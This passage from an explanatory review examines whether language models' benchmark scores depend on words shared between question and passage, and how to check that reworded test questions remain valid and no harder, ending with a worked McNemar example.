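Writing a short explanation before answering helped models most on two-step questions. Banerjee and colleagues found that asking for up to three sentences of reasoning and then the answer, instead of an answer with line citations, raised accuracy by an average of 27.2 points on two-step questions and 8.5 on one-step questions. Adding the reasoning while keeping the citations raised accuracy by 12.3 and 2.2 points, respectively.

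Reasoning may have helped by recreating the missing overlap. A model that writes that brandade contains fish, and that vegans do not eat fish, has produced the word *vegan*, which it can then match to the needle. Banerjee and colleagues did not test this, and the reasoning may instead have helped with the inference after the model found the needle.

Search systems have a similar weakness. Banerjee and colleagues ranked the lines of each haystack by how similar their vectors were to the question's. For two-step questions, a system had to return about 202,000 of a million characters to be sure of including the evidence. The neural search systems tested in FORMBENCH lost about half their score on queries rewritten to avoid the passage's words.

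The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published NoLiMa scores. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens and more. Several models did well on its easier tasks, but scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. The benchmark does not compare questions with and without shared words, so it does not show whether these models still depend on shared words.

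### Shared words in a model's internal vectors

Other research looks for the influence of shared words inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces new vectors for the words. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words gives one vector for the sentence. If the model represented meaning alone, a sentence's vector would be closer to the vector of its paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning.

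Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with groups of three sentences. An invented example is "The dog chased the cat", its paraphrase "The cat was chased by the dog" and the distractor "The cat chased the dog", which has the same words as the first sentence but reverses the meaning. A layer succeeds on a group if

distance(original, paraphrase) < the smaller of distance(original, distractor) and distance(paraphrase, distractor)

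If the distances were random, each of the three pairs would be closest a third of the time, so the success rate would be about 33%.

The models were versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after training to follow instructions, and two embedding models, which developers train to place texts with similar meanings close together. Shared words caused errors throughout the layers of the Llama and Gemma models, though less often in the later layers. Instruction training improved the later layers and left the earlier ones almost unchanged. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the models learn to rely on shared words during initial training, when surface cues often help them predict the next word.

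The embedding models were almost perfect on one set of sentences, in which the distractor changed a name or other entity. They did much worse on a second set when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Training on similarity of meaning therefore reduced the influence of shared words but did not remove it.

These experiments measured distances between short sentences, so they do not show how often shared words mislead a model that is answering questions. A model can also use information that is lost when its word vectors are averaged, since attention works on the individual words. Still, the experiments make it plausible that even a model trained to follow instructions finds a sentence more easily when the question repeats words from it.

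## Checking that a rewritten question still tests the same thing

A lower score on rewritten questions is evidence of string matching only if the new questions ask the same thing as the old ones and are no harder in other ways. Most NoLiMa questions fail the second condition because they require outside knowledge as well as sharing few words with the needle. Changing even one or two words in an ordinary benchmark question can cause similar problems.

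### Other reasons for a lower score

The table gives five rewordings of the invented question "When was the Meridian Bridge closed after a flood damaged its northern pier?" The accepted answer is still 1978 for all five. Each rewording could lower a system's score even if the system never matched words between the question and the passage.

| Problem | Rewording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | When did a flood destroy the Meridian Bridge? | The flood damaged one pier, so the question has no answer. |
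| Ambiguity | When did traffic on the Meridian Bridge change? | Traffic started in 1932 and stopped in 1978, so both dates fit. |
| Odd phrasing | The Meridian Bridge's being shut was when, after the flood? | The grammar is hard to follow. |
| Rarer words | When did an inundation occasion the Meridian Bridge's closure? | A reader has to know *inundation* and the verb *occasion*. |
| Outside knowledge | When did the bridge that opened in the year of Franklin Roosevelt's first election as US president close? | A reader has to know that the year was 1932. |

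A rewrite that changes a question's meaning makes the accepted answer wrong, and an ambiguous rewrite makes it only one of several correct answers, so even careful readers lose marks. Odd phrasing, rare words and a need for outside knowledge leave the accepted answer correct but make it harder to find. One rewrite can have several of these faults, as when automatic synonym substitution turned "How many documents" into "How many text file". Information lost in rewriting is also a possible cause of the drop seen in all six neural search systems on FORMBENCH.

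Memorisation can also make a score fall after rewording. SQuAD's questions have been public since 2016, so a language model may have seen them in training and learned the answers to their exact wording. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured this effect by training four models on the exact wording of 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. Compared with questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the memorised wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had not seen. Rewording a memorised question would therefore lower these models' accuracy by about six points, although GSM8K questions come with no passage in which to match words.

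The scoring procedure can lower a score too. On Opoku and Banahene's GSM8K questions, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% with a limit of 320 tokens per response, and 93.0% when they raised the limit to 768 tokens and accepted a second answer format. If a rewording makes a model reason for longer, more of its responses could exceed such a limit. Opoku and Banahene checked this for three models and found that the limit cut off responses to original and reworded questions about equally often.

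### Why an unchanged score does not prove comprehension

The answer-type and answer-position shortcuts do not depend on shared words, so they can keep a score high after rewriting. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, describe a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower, wanders off and finally goes into a forest. To answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?", a reader should have to connect *she* with the princess and *escaping* with the climb, but a system might find "forest" just by looking for a place.

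One proposed way to test whether a question needs a skill is to remove the feature that calls for it. For example, to test whether a question requires coreference resolution, a researcher could replace the passage's pronouns with meaningless nouns. If people still answer correctly, the question does not depend on the pronouns. This would be a useful check on coreference substitution, which is supposed to make readers connect two expressions.

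Systems can be tested in a similar way by withholding the passage. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, trained RoBERTa on the answer options of RACE, a benchmark of English exams, without the passages or questions. The model scored 39.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewording the questions would not have changed that score.

Memorisation can also keep a score high. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, 19 of the 25 points that models gained carried over to new wordings. A score may stay the same because the rewording did not lower overlap with the answer sentence, for example when a pronoun replaces a name that occurs only in another sentence. The system may also have got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and as many others right that it had previously got wrong.

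### Audits of rewritten questions

Si and colleagues built the benchmark AdvRACE by altering RACE, and one of the rewriting methods they tried failed. It paraphrased passage sentences with a neural network that rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern. Paid annotators then answered 50 randomly chosen questions, with "unanswerable" as an extra option, and chose that option for 15 of them. In 13 of these cases the passage had lost key information, and in the other two the annotators could not make sense of the text. Si and colleagues left the paraphrased set out of AdvRACE.

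Without this check, the paraphrased set would have looked like evidence against the models. RoBERTa scored 83.7% on the original questions and 72.3% on the paraphrased set, and three other models lost between 9 and 12 points. Unanswerable questions could explain all of RoBERTa's loss. If 30% of the questions had no answer, and RoBERTa did as well on those as it did when it saw only the options, its expected score would be

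0.7 × 83.7 + 0.3 × 39.8 ≈ 70.5

which is slightly below its actual score. The 30% is itself uncertain, because a sample of 50 is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 19% and 44%. Lai and colleagues, who paraphrased by back-translation, found a lower rate of four unanswerable questions in 40.

#### Paraphrases by language models

Newer language models write fluently, but their paraphrases can still be wrong. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), three annotators judged a sample of model-written rewrites of test items. They rated 99.67% as clear and natural and 97.83% as having the same meaning as the original. But only 91.67% kept the intended answer, and 90.67% made sense without the original item.

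The quality of paraphrases also varies with the model that writes them. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) tests models on questions about simulated folders of research data. A program wrote each question from a template, so its answer was certain, and three language models then reworded the questions. Bentham and Srikumar compared 50 questions with each model's paraphrases. The table gives the share of paraphrases that kept the original meaning, along with the accuracy of two strong models on 500 questions.

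| Wording | Same meaning | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | – | 49.2 | 43.7 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 48.0 | 41.9 |
| Paraphrased by Qwen3 4B | 78% | 43.0 | 28.7 |
| Paraphrased by Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 39.1 | 27.8 |

Both models scored lower as the paraphrases became less faithful. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than two points on the paraphrases that nearly always kept the meaning, but someone who had only Gemma's paraphrases might have concluded that it was very sensitive to wording.

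One of Gemma's paraphrases slightly changes the meaning of the template. The template asks about files in which the pH is 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0, while the paraphrase asks about acidity that "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0". If the data included a file with a pH of 4.5, the two questions could have different answers. The paraphrase also replaces the column name "residual_glucose" with a description of glucose remaining after fermentation. This change fairly tests whether a model can connect a description with a label, so the drop in scores reflects both legitimate difficulty and paraphrasing errors.

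Synonym substitutions are especially hard to check. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrase short scenarios from a social-bias benchmark. Annotators judged whether 4,452 of the paraphrases followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. On synonym substitutions, Cohen's kappa between two annotators was only 0.225 for GPT-4o and 0.161 for DeepSeek, where 0 is chance agreement. On preposition changes, kappa was 0.755 and 0.923. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

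Chataigner and colleagues also built an automatic filter from measures of similarity and fluency. It accepted about 91% of the synonym paraphrases that people had approved, but people had rejected a third of all the synonym paraphrases it accepted. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so that third probably includes some acceptable paraphrases.

#### Language models as judges

Researchers often use another language model to check the paraphrases. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses a model to judge whether altered test items keep their meaning, and for one type of change this is the only check on meaning.

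Such a judge can miss a change that it would catch in isolation. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of a text in which people "often mistake" familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected a version that only changed *often* to *always*, but approved a broader rewrite containing the same change, which it labeled minor. When the researchers gave it a checklist, it rejected the broader rewrite too and found a second change. The researchers had planted one change in each rewrite, but a review of 24 rewrites found an unplanned change of meaning in 20 of them. These texts were longer than a typical question, which left more room for accidental changes.

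Model judges can also be too strict. *FaithformBench* (2026) used a language model to introduce errors into steps of mathematical reasoning, and three other models checked whether the altered steps were wrong. In seven of nine disagreements with human annotators, the models rejected an alteration that people accepted. Rejecting good rewrites makes the test smaller. Scores can also drop for reasons unrelated to shared words if a judge accepts bad rewrites.

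### Whether people find the rewritten questions harder

A reworded question can keep its meaning and still be harder for everyone. If people also do worse on it, part of a system's drop in score may be due to ordinary difficulty. Research on language tests has examined what makes questions hard for people, but it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of shared words.

Freedle and Kostin (1993), in *The Prediction of TOEFL Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages*, studied 213 reading questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Eight features accounted for 33% of the variation in difficulty, and all eight described the passage or its relation to the question. Freedle and Kostin call features of that relation "text/item overlap", a term that covers more than shared words.

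Their later study of TOEFL listening questions, *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, defines the term as any feature that depends on both the question and the passage, such as where in the talk the relevant information occurs. So the 33% does not measure the effect of lexical overlap.

The listening study used 337 questions about 69 short talks and measured each question's difficulty from the answers of about 2,000 people. Questions about information near the start of a talk tended to be easier, and those with negatives in their options harder. Items also tended to be easier when the question contained pronouns or other referring expressions, and harder when the correct option did. Coreference substitution may therefore not always make a question harder for people, although these are correlations from a listening test.

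Rarer words can also add difficulty. *Text Variables as Item Difficulty Predictors* reports that the Lexile measure, which combines word frequency and sentence length, explained 34% of the variation in the difficulty of reading questions. Because the measure describes texts rather than single questions and does not separate word frequency from sentence length, this result does not show how much one rare synonym matters.

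Subtracting the drop in people's scores from the drop in a system's score may not isolate the effect of string matching, because people may match words too. Freedle and Kostin raise the possibility that test takers tend to choose the option with the most words from the passage. If people lose marks because they can no longer match words, subtracting their drop removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

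Fluent readers with plenty of time have less need to match words, so they are better for checking whether a question is answerable. But their scores may be too close to 100% to measure added difficulty well. Response times would help, since a harder question can take longer to answer even when people get it right.

### A checking procedure

A researcher can separate most of these explanations with the following steps.

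1. Write the low-overlap questions and count the shared words in each sentence of the passage. Fix the wording before scoring any system.
2. Write a control paraphrase of each question that keeps the shared words. For example, "After a flood damaged its northern pier, when was the Meridian Bridge closed?" keeps all seven content words of the original.
3. Give the passage and one version of each question to people who have not seen the other versions, the accepted answer or any system's results. Let them answer or mark the question as unanswerable, with a reason such as missing information or several correct answers.
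4. Use different people for each version, because someone who has answered one version will remember the answer. Compare their accuracy on all three versions.
5. Remove every invalid question from all versions, whether or not the systems answered it correctly.
6. Compare each system's answers question by question, both between the original and the low-overlap version and between the control and the low-overlap version.

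Settling the new wording before testing any system prevents a researcher from choosing the rewordings that happen to make a system fail. When Si and colleagues replaced words in RACE to mislead RoBERTa, RoBERTa lost 13 points, while three other models lost 4 to 6 points on the same questions.

The control paraphrase measures how much rewording alone lowers scores, which can be a lot. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2026 study by Xiao and Cheng in which models with no prior exposure to HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases than on the originals. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different changes that preserve meaning, including replacing spaces with tabs, acted largely as interchangeable sources of noise. A drop in score after synonym substitution could therefore be noise that any other such change would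 also cause. The control also helps account for memorised wording, because both paraphrases differ from the version that the model may have seen in training.

Opoku and Banahene used a separate set of unpublished questions as their control. This assumes that rewording lowers scores about as much on those questions as on the benchmark's own. Paraphrasing the same questions avoids that assumption, but the control still needs to be large enough. Opoku and Banahene's control sets had only 40 to 60 questions, compared with 200 in each benchmark sample. On 40 science questions, one small model scored 8.8 points higher on the reworded versions than on the originals, with a margin of error of 11 points. Treating that figure as exact would have made it look as if the model had memorised the benchmark. They recommend a control at least as large as the main sample.

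### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 180 of 200 questions correctly in their original wording and 160 after synonym substitution. It has lost 30 correct answers and gained 10. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only these 40 changed answers:

McNemar statistic = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

If the rewording made no difference, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A statistic of 10 or more would then occur only about twice in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.002). The system almost certainly does worse on the new questions, but the test does not show why.

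Now suppose people check the new questions and find that 20 of the 30 lost ones are invalid. Removing those 20 leaves 180 questions, of which the system answers 160 correctly in each version. It has lost 10 answers and gained 10, so the statistic is zero, and the faulty questions account for the whole drop.

Checking only the lost questions would bias this result, because invalid questions among the gains would stay in. In their study of Wikipedia edits, Wu and colleagues asked people to check 210 cases in which a model had gone from right to wrong, but did not report the same check for cases in which models had gone from wrong to right. In the invented example, suppose that a check of all 200 questions also found four invalid ones among the gains. Removing these too would leave 10 losses and 6 gains in 176 questions, a statistic of 1, which chance could easily produce.

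Removing invalid items does not always change a result much. In *FaithformBench*, the judges rejected 2.2% of 12,784 altered reasoning steps, and removing them changed no score by more than 0.01.

If all 200 rewritten questions had been valid, the interpretation of the drop would have depended on the control paraphrase. If the system answered 174 of the controls correctly, rewording alone would account for six of the 20 lost marks, and lower overlap for up to 14, or seven percentage points. If it answered 24 questions correctly only in the control version and 10 only in the low-overlap version, McNemar's statistic would be 14² / 34, or about 5.8 (p ≈ 0.02). Rarer words could still account for some of those 14 marks, so people's accuracy on both versions matters.

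A small audit may miss enough faulty questions to affect the result. If 10 of the 200 questions were invalid, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about one time in 20. Those 10 could account for half of the 20-mark drop. It is therefore worth having people check every question in a test of this size.
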